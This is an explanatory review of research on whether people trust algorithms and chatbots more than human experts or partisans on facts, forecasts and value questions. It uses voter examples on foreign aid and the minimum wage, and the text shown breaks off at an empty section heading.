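# Do people trust algorithms more than humans on politically contested questions?

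## Trust, reliance and legitimacy, and the two rival findings about algorithms

Researchers who study trust in algorithms ask whether people accept a judgment more or less readily when it comes from a machine rather than a human. In older papers, the algorithm is often just a statistical formula that forecasts, for example, how well a student will do. Newer studies also cover large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. When a dispute runs along party lines, each side may suspect a human judge of belonging to the other, whereas a machine belongs to no party. Whether people therefore trust the machine more is an empirical question, separate from whether they should. Two famous findings from psychology on trust in algorithms seem to contradict each other, and neither comes from an experiment on politics.

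### One claim, two checkers

Suppose a candidate for the US Senate says that foreign aid takes up a fifth of the federal budget. Anna, a voter who would have guessed about the same, reads two checks of the claim. A newspaper's fact-checker went through the accounts and rated it false because the share is about 1%. A chatbot given the same claim also called it false and gave the same figure. If the two checks differ only in their source, any difference in how Anna responds to them must come from what she thinks of newspapers and chatbots. The chatbot is an AI arbiter, an AI system that gives a verdict on a dispute between people. The fact-checker is the comparator, the human against whom we measure trust in the machine.

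Anna's trust is her readiness to accept the verdict without redoing the sums. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) uses a common definition from earlier research, in which trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. Anna is vulnerable in a small way, because if the 1% figure is wrong, she will repeat a falsehood and perhaps vote on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the source and consists of qualities like ability, goodwill and integrity, but people may not trust a source that has them.

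Reliance is how far her answer moves towards the advice, regardless of what she says about the adviser. She may dismiss the newspaper as partisan but still revise her answer from 20% to 5% because an exact figure is hard to ignore, or praise the chatbot's fairness but keep her answer at 20%. Irlenbusch reports a philosophical distinction in which reliance needs only an observed regularity, while trust usually includes an expectation of goodwill. His own survey, however, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty. This definition suits an economist, who observes choices, but it also means that two papers with "trust" in the title may have measured different things.

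Legitimacy matters when the verdict affects other people. Suppose the social network that carries the candidate's speech deletes every post its checker rates false. Anna may believe the 1% figure, repeat it to her friends, and still think that no company's chatbot has the right to delete what a Senate candidate said. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that others should obey, which experimenters can measure by asking them. Whether the chatbot actually has that right is a question of normative legitimacy, which polls can't settle.

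The share of foreign aid is a contested question, meaning one on which political groups disagree, over the facts, the values or both. Difficulty alone does not make a question contested. Guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph is hard, but no party has a line on it. Contested questions take three forms, and foreign aid can supply all of them:

- What share of the budget goes to aid is a politicised fact. The accounts contain an answer, but accepting it helps one side's case.
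- Whether a country ought to spend money abroad while some of its own citizens go without is a value dispute, and the accounts are silent on it.
- How much to spend next year is a decision that binds a group. Somebody has to fix a figure, and those who lose the argument must live with it.

A chatbot with a perfect record on budget figures has shown nothing about whether it should set the budget.

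### Forecasters who watched the algorithm err

The best-known evidence that people shun algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Algorithm aversion means trusting or using a judgment less because it comes from an algorithm rather than a human. Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, yet people often prefer the human forecast. The researchers suspected that this happens because people see the algorithm make mistakes.

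In the first of their five studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast each student's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how far off each one was. A third saw its own forecasts and the model's side by side, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or for the model's, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

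The model was more accurate than the humans in every study. The humans' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97% larger in a task that asked for a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model forecast chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, which had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecast, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, though in the smaller of the two airline studies this difference could have been chance.

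Pride in their own judgment cannot fully explain why people avoided the algorithm, because the effect appeared again in the last study, where the human alternative was an earlier participant they did not know. In *Algorithm Aversion*, a short review of the paper, Kluver puts the share choosing the algorithm at roughly 60 to 70% before people saw it perform and 20 to 40% afterwards. The 60 to 70% range does not fit the airline task, where people who had not seen the algorithm perform had no clear preference.

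Confidence ratings showed the same pattern. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. The human made larger errors, but seeing them reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this. A demand for perfection, which Dietvorst and colleagues considered as an explanation, would not have led people to choose the human, because people in every group still thought the model more likely to be perfect. The control group in the larger airline study did expect far too much of the model, predicting that it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right when it ranked only six correctly. Some exploratory ratings may point to a better explanation. Participants judged humans better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice, so they may have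 expected the human's errors, but not the model's, to diminish.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation that Dietvorst has since proposed with Soaham Bharti. They suggest that human forecasts vary more in quality than algorithmic ones, and that people accept the risk of a very bad forecast for the chance of a very good one.

Either way, the original effect depends on people recognising an error as an error. In the laboratory, they saw the true percentile on the screen after every forecast. Contested questions seldom come with a revealed answer, or at least not one that both sides accept, and a voter who is sure of the 20% may count the algorithm's 1% as the mistake. The researchers' own political example was Nate Silver's statistical forecast of the 2012 US presidential election, which, unlike most contested questions, could be checked against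 a result on a fixed date. The forecast named the winner in all 50 states and silenced its critics, but the researchers doubted that the enthusiasm would extend to less perfect algorithms.

### Advice that differed only in its label

Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the reverse. Algorithm appreciation means trusting or using a judgment more because it comes from an algorithm and not from a human. Their participants knew nothing about the adviser's record. Each made an estimate, received a piece of advice, and then made a final estimate. The measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance between first estimate and advice that a person travels:

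weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Anna first guesses 20%, reads the advice of 1% and ends at 10%, her weight of advice is (10 − 20) / (1 − 20), which is 10/19, or about 0.53, so she moved slightly more than halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. We can't tell from her 0.53 alone whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine, since she might have moved just as far for a newspaper. To test that, we need a second group for comparison. Suppose similar voters hear the same 1% from the fact-checker and on average move from 20% to 14%, a weight of 6/19, or about 0.32. If voters were randomly assigned to their source of advice, the gap between 0.53 and 0.32 is algorithm appreciation.

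Logg and colleagues gave groups identical advice but described its source differently, without lying. They averaged many earlier participants' guesses. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully tell one group that the number came from an algorithm and another that it came from people. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and he weighed 164. In other experiments, participants predicted next week's rank of songs on the Billboard chart, or how attractive and funny one stranger would find another.

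| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm | Weight of advice, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph again, with one other person as the human | 154, a third of whom chose their adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labeling the same advice as coming from an algorithm rather than a person increased the weight people gave it by 12 to 16 points. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic-attraction result, with a prize for accuracy, and on average they wrongly expected human advice to get 14 points more weight.

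In a further experiment, participants relied more on an algorithm than on a person, but still far less than they should have. They learned that the algorithm had combined the guesses of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person drawn from that pool. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. To be most accurate, they should have given the algorithm a weight close to 1 and the person 0.5.

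People's preference for the algorithm also depended on whose estimate it was compared with. The team reused the airline task from the 2015 paper, without any information about past performance, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be ordinary confidence in one's own opinion.

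The last experiment comes nearest to politics. It compared 301 members of the public, recruited online, with 70 professionals in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and then gave probabilities for three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from a person, but the public did better when it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely disregarded useful information.

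This finding supports only limited conclusions. Seventy people who answered a survey on professional mailing lists do not represent their profession, and they resisted advice in general. The advice was not always good either. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on 29 December. Although Brexit divided people bitterly, participants only had to predict whether Britain would start to leave by a certain date, not judge whether it should.

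The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, too, people who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The 2015 paper shows that people become less willing to use the model after seeing it make errors. Later writers cited it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, a claim the paper did not make.

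### The machine heuristic

Neither paper explains why people would expect a machine to be fair. One explanation is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine's judgment is objective. The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008 as part of his MAIN model, a theory of how people judge the credibility of digital media. He wrote that someone who learns that a machine chose a news story infers that "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2026).

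In Sundar's theory, a feature of a website or device gives a cue about the source, such as a note that a computer picked the stories. The cue brings a ready-made rule to mind, and the reader applies that rule to the content instead of examining it. As support, Sundar cited an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass, in which people read identical online news stories but were told different things about who had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when told that a computer had selected them than when told that news editors had, and highest when told that other users had. The participants rated quality, not neutrality, so the experiment did not directly measure the machine heuristic, which was Sundar's interpretation of the result.

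He also expected the shortcut to weaken when an interface looks or behaves like a person, so it is unclear how well the shortcut applies to a chatbot that makes small talk. Waddell, writing about automated news, adds that the influence of such shortcuts depends on other conditions.

On contested questions, the heuristic produces perceived neutrality, the belief that a source takes no side, whether or not that belief is true. The experiments on weights and songs can't isolate this effect, because the weight of advice is the same whether a person follows an algorithm because it seems competent or because it seems impartial. Competence is the likelier reason when the task is to judge a photograph of a stranger, since ideology has little to do with the answer. Anna may judge competence and impartiality separately, thinking the newspaper's fact-checker perfectly able to read a budget but suspecting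 that he doesn't want to.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

By 2025 many experiments had accumulated, and several teams pooled them in meta-analyses, which convert each result to a common unit and then average them. The usual unit is Cohen's d, which is the mean response to the AI minus the mean response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual responses spread. A negative d means that people favoured the human.

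Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, gathered 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades of research on consumers. The average was d = −0.21. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would put an AI adviser about 0.3 points below a human one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

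The aversion behind that modest average was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It was weaker in more realistic studies, and it declined over time to nearly zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and also found a small, declining aversion.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, examined when people prefer AI to humans. They pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each decision context on how capable AI seems compared with humans and how much the task seems to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans in all other contexts (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in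 certain domains but not others*, people favour AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, even where it performs as well as people do, because they want someone to consider them as individuals.

The framework is useful, but it predicts less precisely than the two averages may suggest. In the supplement, Qin and colleagues give a range in which a new study should fall with 80% probability. For the favourable contexts, with outliers removed, it runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new experiment could meet both conditions and still find mild aversion. The articles in their list also stop at 2022, and public ideas of what AI does better than humans have surely changed since. The large reviews also contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found appreciation more pronounced for physical robots than for software,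 while Zehnle and colleagues found responses to robots the most negative of all.

### What a political test has to settle

The framework predicts algorithm appreciation in Anna's case, because chatbots are plausibly good at looking up budget shares and the size of the aid budget does not depend on her personal circumstances. But it does not account for the verdict embarrassing her candidate, because most of the pooled studies concern judgments that could not do so, such as skin-cancer diagnoses. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the articles included in the average concern news, police or government, and none mentions a partisan dispute.

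The omission matters because an average can hide opposing preferences. Suppose that people whose side gains from a verdict prefer the AI by d = 0.4, and people whose side loses prefer the human by the same amount. With equal numbers on both sides, the average is zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the source makes no difference. MIT Sloan describes a mild version of this in the labour market, where a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work for which AI is ideal, while the applicant sees it as deeply personal. Coders who give one score to "screening job applicants" hide this difference.

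Anyone testing whether people trust the algorithm more on contested questions therefore has to make at least five choices, and each can change the answer.

- What is judged. The checker can report the budget share, forecast what a cut in aid would do, or rule on whether the cut would be right.
- Which human is the comparator. An anonymous participant, a panel of experts and a journalist from the other side's newspaper are very different rivals for a machine, and experiments with partisan sources exist for this reason.
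- Whose side the verdict favours. A design in which the AI always corrects the same party cannot separate trust in machines from pleasure or annoyance at the result.
- What counts as trust. Ratings of a source and actual changes of mind can diverge. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human content about equally as bystanders but preferred the human when they had to decide whether to follow the advice.
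- Whether the verdict binds anyone. Anna can shrug off a fact-check that she dislikes. If the same verdict deletes a post or sets a budget, her opinion of its accuracy no longer settles whether she will accept it.

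## Settling whether the question is one of fact, forecast or value

Suppose a US state is arguing over whether to raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Anna supports the increase because she thinks that nobody who works full time should be poor. Her neighbour opposes it because he expects small shops to lay off staff. Their dispute has at least three parts:

- How many people in the state earn less than $15 now? This is a factual claim, and payroll records can settle it.
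- How many jobs will the higher wage cost over the next two years? This is a forecast. Time will settle it only partly, since nobody will ever see how many jobs there would have been at $12.
- Is a raise for many people worth the loss of some jobs? This is a value judgment, and no record or later event can settle it.

Most political disputes mix fact, forecast and value, because anyone who favours a policy must believe something about the present, expect something from the change, and care more about its benefits than its drawbacks. Anna and her neighbour could agree that 5,000 jobs will go and still vote differently. The answer "raise it" depends on all three parts, so a voter who rejects that answer from a machine may be objecting to any of them.

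### The same task under two descriptions

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) sorted tasks by how objective they seem. Objective tasks involve facts that people can count or measure, while subjective tasks are open to interpretation and rest more on opinion or intuition. The laboratory studies had over 1,400 participants, and the field studies reached over 56,000 people through Facebook advertisements.

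People trusted algorithms more with objective tasks than with subjective ones. In one field study, advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' summary for marketers, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm.

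Another experiment changed only the description of the task. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the numerical description and 0.22 under the emotional one. The difference nearly disappeared among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions (0.40 and 0.36).

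Castelo and colleagues advise companies to use this effect by making tasks seem more objective. In their test on dating advice, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), an advertisement that praised "objective, quantifiable data" drew more clicks than a neutral one. The same technique could mislead people if a political campaign used it.

Suppose an AI system predicts that the $15 wage will give 200,000 workers an average of $2,000 more a year and put 5,000 people out of jobs that pay $24,000. The gains come to $400 million and the losses to $120 million, so the system reports a net benefit of $280 million and recommends the increase. This subtraction gives equal weight to a dollar lost by someone who is now unemployed and a dollar gained by someone in work. If a lost dollar counts four times as much, the weighted losses are $480 million, which exceeds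 the gains, and the system would recommend against the increase. Choosing the weight is a design decision that depends on values, and facts alone cannot settle it. Castelo and colleagues' results suggest that voters would trust the recommendation more because it looks like a calculation.

### Checking headlines and judging economic forecasts

People seem to trust machines and humans about equally to check facts. Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed 291 US residents six news headlines as simulated social media posts. They labeled the posts as checked by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. When a post was rated false, they cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

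McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that participants trusted AI more to spot warning signs in the wording and humans more to piece together evidence from several sources. Participants assumed that AI was accurate and objective (the machine heuristic) but also distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and these two beliefs offset each other.

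Even the category of "fact" may therefore be too broad for a test. Counting the workers who earn less than $15 an hour only requires scanning data, but determining whether past minimum wage increases destroyed jobs requires weighing studies that disagree, and people may well prefer a human for that.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), 349 people in the UK each judged whether five answers to economic problems were correct, and earned 50p for every right judgment. Some read that the answers came from academic economists, others that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group learned nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever the stated source. About half the participants got "objective" problems with a clear mathematical solution, and the rest got "subjective" ones that called for judgment under uncertainty.

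The design follows from a model with two possible sources of aversion. People may believe that algorithms are less able, or they may simply dislike them:

human advantage = w × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the reader can learn little about an answer's quality from the answer itself and so relies on her beliefs about the source, and it approaches 0 when the quality is obvious. Suppose the gap in believed ability is 1 point and the gap in dislike is 0.3. The human's advantage is then 1.1 points on an unclear question with w = 0.8 and 0.5 on a clear one with w = 0.2. The part of the aversion that shrinks as questions become clearer comes from beliefs about ability, and the part that remains on a perfectly clear question is dislike.

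Antoniou found no clear effect of labelling answers as economists' or chatbots' on either subjective or objective problems. Each participant's score was the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect, from −5 to 5. Answers labelled as economists' scored 0.26 points higher than those labelled as chatbots' on the subjective problems and 0.12 points lower on the objective ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. But the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the subjective problems, so it could have missed a modest aversion to chatbots.

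Participants also never had to choose between an economist and a chatbot. Antoniou suggests that aversion to algorithms may matter more when people hand over a decision and might regret it, but the experiment did not test this.

The "subjective" problems asked for forecasts, so they were not about values either. One asked whether a rent freeze would help more people find a home within five years. Another, close to the minimum wage case, described a law that forces employers to pay workers of one ethnic group 50% more than comparable employees. Participants had to predict how the law would affect a newcomer from that group looking for a first job, not judge whether it would be fair. The experiment took its correct answers from a 70% consensus among academic economists.

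### Decisions about life and liberty

People react far more strongly when a machine makes a decision about someone's life or freedom. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the US and Canada. In one, participants read that either a human committee or a supercomputer would make parole decisions, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. The committee scored 3.42 and the supercomputer 1.80. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. Both gaps are about 1.6 standard deviations, more than seven times the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found in consumer research.

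Fear of bad results cannot fully explain this. In another study, people found it less acceptable for a computer to decide on a risky operation for an injured child than for a doctor to do so (2.71 against 3.43), even though the operation succeeded completely.

Bigman and Gray proposed that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated CompNet at 2.73 for abilities such as thinking and planning, compared with 3.88 for the committee. For feelings such as fear, guilt or compassion, they rated CompNet at 1.20 and the committee at 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability. A more direct test gave weaker support. When a medical computer spoke in an emotional voice and described itself as having feelings, participants rated it as slightly more able to feel but did not find its role significantly more acceptable.

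It is unclear how far these results apply to political verdicts. Participants said whether the machine should decide and whether it should be forbidden to, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to trust in an answer. They were more accepting of a machine that only advised. Of 100 people who could choose who would decide on the operation, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and four the computer alone.

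The aversion may not be specific to moral decisions, either. Bigman and Gray acknowledged that they had not tested whether it also arises for other decisions. High stakes may explain some of it. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), people were less willing to use an algorithm when the consequences were serious, even though it clearly outperformed a human expert.

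A better record could overcome much of the resistance, at least in a direct comparison. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95%, 72% chose it. But nobody can calculate a success rate for a machine that judges whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs, because even specialists don't agree on the right answers to such questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that medical ethicists, for example, disagree about general principles as well as particular cases.

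### Moral advice from chatbots

Bigman and Gray's machines gave decisions without reasons, whereas a chatbot can explain its answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university undergraduates, without knowing who or what had written them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to writing style, as its title indicates.

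Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Gray had documented the aversion to moral machines in 2018. They had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's *New York Times* advice column. The raters found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", Scientific American reported. The two did not differ significantly on nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

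The raters in these studies did not know that a machine had written some of the advice. High ratings therefore show that they liked the text, but not whether they would trust a machine.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, separated the two. Each of their 642 participants considered five dilemmas from the same column. The study compared Appiah's advice with advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, written in imitation of his style.

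| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with true labels | The more useful piece of advice | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | The more useful piece of advice | 53.7% |

Revealing the sources reduced the share of people choosing the AI by about 7 percentage points, since the last two groups differed only in the labels. The 19-point difference between the first two groups is harder to interpret. Reading the advice may have reassured people, as the researchers had predicted, but the question also changed from whose advice they wanted to which advice was more useful. Antoniou's model gives a reason to expect some reassurance, because people who have not seen the advice can judge it only by its source.

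The dilemmas also limit what we can learn about politics from the study. Most concerned private conduct, such as infidelity or moving someone's unattended beach gear, on which political parties have no position. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than people who had not. The researchers noticed that these four were less emotional than the rest, and that Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

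People may also distrust machines because they expect them to be utilitarian, judging an action by the total good and harm it causes. Utilitarianism can approve of sacrificing one person to save several. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on military dilemmas, one participant wrote of the robot, "He only sees the end goal." Another called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. This response separates factual questions from moral ones, as a good experiment should. Participants with either adviser struggled with the conflict between saving more lives and respecting moral rules, but those with the robot often questioned its moral authority as well.

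*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites other experiments in which people considered utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. The findings are compatible if people expect machines to add up outcomes, and excuse them for it, but do not want moral guidance from something that reasons this way. The $280 million calculation for the minimum wage adds up outcomes in this way. People who accept its figures may still reject a machine's advice to act on the total.

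### What to expect on the minimum wage

No experiment described here tested all three parts of the minimum wage dispute. The predictions below extend results from other topics and leave out party loyalty.

| Part of the dispute | Likely response to an AI compared with a human expert | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many workers earn less than $15? | Similar trust, perhaps with a small advantage for the AI because the job is counting | The fact-checking study that McVerry describes |
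| How many jobs will the increase cost? | Little difference, but more reliance on the AI if the forecast sounds numerical | Antoniou; the stock-index experiment by Castelo and colleagues |
| Are the raises worth the lost jobs? | A clear preference for the human as adviser, but a nearly even split once people have read both arguments | Meincke and colleagues |

The framework of Qin and colleagues also suggests that people will prefer the AI for the count, since counting is an impersonal task at which machines seem capable. The forecast is less certain than the table indicates, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it err.

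A study is misleading if it tests a question of fact but reports a conclusion about a question of value. Suppose researchers tell 1,000 voters how many workers earn less than $15 an hour, attributing the figure to a chatbot for half of them and to an economist for the rest. The voters move further towards the chatbot's figure, and the researchers announce in a press release that people trust AI more than experts on the minimum wage. The experiment only shows that voters trust the chatbot more than the economist on the number of low-paid workers. Someone could misreport Antoniou's study in the same way by taking "subjective" to mean "about values".

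An objection to a computer making a decision is also easy to mistake for distrust of its forecasts. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer deciding on parole, but they might still have accepted its estimate of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

Sometimes a single judgment combines fact and value. In one scenario from *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions* (Liu and Moore, 2022), an AI system detects that a loan manager has rejected same-sex couples unusually often, and participants say whether someone should investigate him. The rejection rate is a fact, but whether it justifies an investigation depends partly on values.

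To find out whether people treat facts and values differently, researchers need to ask about both and compare the human's lead over the machine on each. If the economist beats the chatbot by 0.1 points on the wage count and by 0.6 on the value judgment, the difference of 0.5 measures how much more people favour the human on values. Such differences are hard to estimate precisely. Antoniou compared objective and subjective problems this way and found that the human's lead was 0.39 points larger on the subjective ones. The standard error was 0.50, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.4.

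The value question also needs a different measure of trust. Researchers can pay participants for judging a wage count correctly, but they have no correct answer to reward when the question is whether the raises are worth the lost jobs. They can record whether people end up agreeing with the machine's answer, but someone who already agreed with it will seem to trust the machine even if its advice made no difference.

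## Choosing the human judge to compare with

Whether people seem to prefer the human or the machine also depends on which human the researchers choose. Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that 200,000 people in her state earn less than $15 an hour, and she rates its trustworthiness at 5 on a seven-point scale. If they gave her the same figure, she would rate a labour economist with no party ties at 6, a campaigner from her own party at 5.2, a newspaper reporter at 4.5 and a campaigner from the other party at 3. With the same rating for the chatbot, researchers would report algorithm aversion if they compared it with the economist and algorithm appreciation if they compared it with the opposing campaigner.

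Most of the human judges in the experiments described so far were strangers, doctors or academic economists with no obvious politics. On a contested question, the human judge often has a side, or the audience suspects one. Some researchers have therefore compared AI with partisans, and their results conflict. In one experiment, people preferred an AI even to members of their own party. In another, people trusted AI news as little as news from the other party's favourite television channel.

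### Choosing between an AI and a partisan

The result most favourable to AI comes from a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*. The researchers studied which sources people choose before hearing any answers. In Study 1, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. A "human source" could be a professor or a party spokesman, so this result alone does not show that people were avoiding partisans.

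Study 2 specified the human's party. The 284 participants checked political facts for a reward. They preferred an AI to a member of the opposing party (d = 0.47) and to a member of their own party (d = 0.23), although they recognised that the sources were equally competent. Their preference for the AI was about twice as large when the human belonged to the opposing party.

In Study 3, 277 people sorted shapes into categories, a task on which no party has a position. They still preferred the AI to an opponent, but less strongly (d = 0.19), and they had no preference between the AI and an ally. So people preferred the AI to opponents on both tasks, but to allies only on the political one. In a summary of the work, Laura Globig suggests that people are aware of potential human biases. Anna, for example, may like her party's campaigner and still doubt that he would tell her about a study that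 hurts the party's case.

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had already observed, in *Epistemic spillovers*, that people care about a stranger's politics even when sorting shapes. Their participants learned to classify coloured shapes as "blaps" or "not blaps" while watching the answers of four sources. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than chance. The 97 participants who had correctly learned which sources shared their politics then chose whose answers to see, expecting a bonus for good performance.

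| Source | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% |
| Like-minded and guessing | 30% |
| Opposed and accurate | 24% |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% |

Participants in the older study chose a like-minded guesser more often than an accurate opponent, partly because they misjudged the guessers' ability. They rated the like-minded guesser's competence with shapes at 69 out of 100 and the accurate opponent's at 63. All four sources in that study were algorithms that participants believed to be people. In the newer preprint, participants knew that the sources were equally competent, so this mistake cannot explain why they preferred the AI.

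The preprint's researchers also modelled how people choose. Models of this kind usually treat a decision as a running tally that moves up or down with each consideration that comes to mind. Suppose Anna chooses the chatbot if her tally reaches +10 and the opposing campaigner if it reaches −10. She could favour the chatbot because her tally starts at +4, before she has thought about either source, or because it starts at 0 and drifts upwards as she keeps thinking of reasons to doubt the campaigner. Response times help to distinguish these explanations, because a head start mostly affects quick decisions, whereas a steady drift affects slow ones too.

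In the model, participants' choices were explained by drift, meaning that they built up evidence selectively against the partisans as they deliberated, rather than by an initial preference for AI. Their choices may therefore reflect distrust of partisans more than confidence in machines. The reported comparisons with partisans cannot rule out that participants would have chosen a nonpartisan human expert just as often as the AI. The study also measured whom people wanted to hear from, and someone could consult the chatbot and then reject its answer.

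People may find an AI easier to listen to than a human, even when it openly represents the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 608 people compared a three-minute conversation with a political opponent to time spent contemplating their own death. The typical participant found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, or 5.06 minutes when the partner was an AI trained to represent a typical opponent. These figures measure dread of a conversation, not trust in what the partner says, but they suggest that people's aversion to opposing views is partly aversion to the people who hold them.

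### The partisan gap

Other experiments give people a verdict and ask how credible it is. They often focus on the partisan gap, the difference in a source's ratings when its verdict suits the rater's side and when it does not. The gap is a sign of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's side. Suppose voters rate a human checker and an AI checker on a seven-point scale:

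| Checker | Verdict suits the rater | Verdict does not suit the rater | Partisan gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| AI | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 |

The partisan gap in trust is a third as large for the AI as for the human, but average trust in the two is equal. People who like the verdict trust the human half a point more than the AI, and people who dislike it trust the AI half a point more than the human. A researcher could correctly report that the AI label reduces partisan bias, but not that people trust AI more.

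The averages are also equal only because there are as many welcome verdicts as unwelcome ones. If three in four verdicts go against the rater, the human averages 4.375 and the AI 4.625, but if three in four go the rater's way, the human averages 5.125 and the AI 4.875. A small partisan gap can also reflect low trust, since a checker that everyone rates at 2 regardless of the verdict has no gap.

### The same fact-check under different labels

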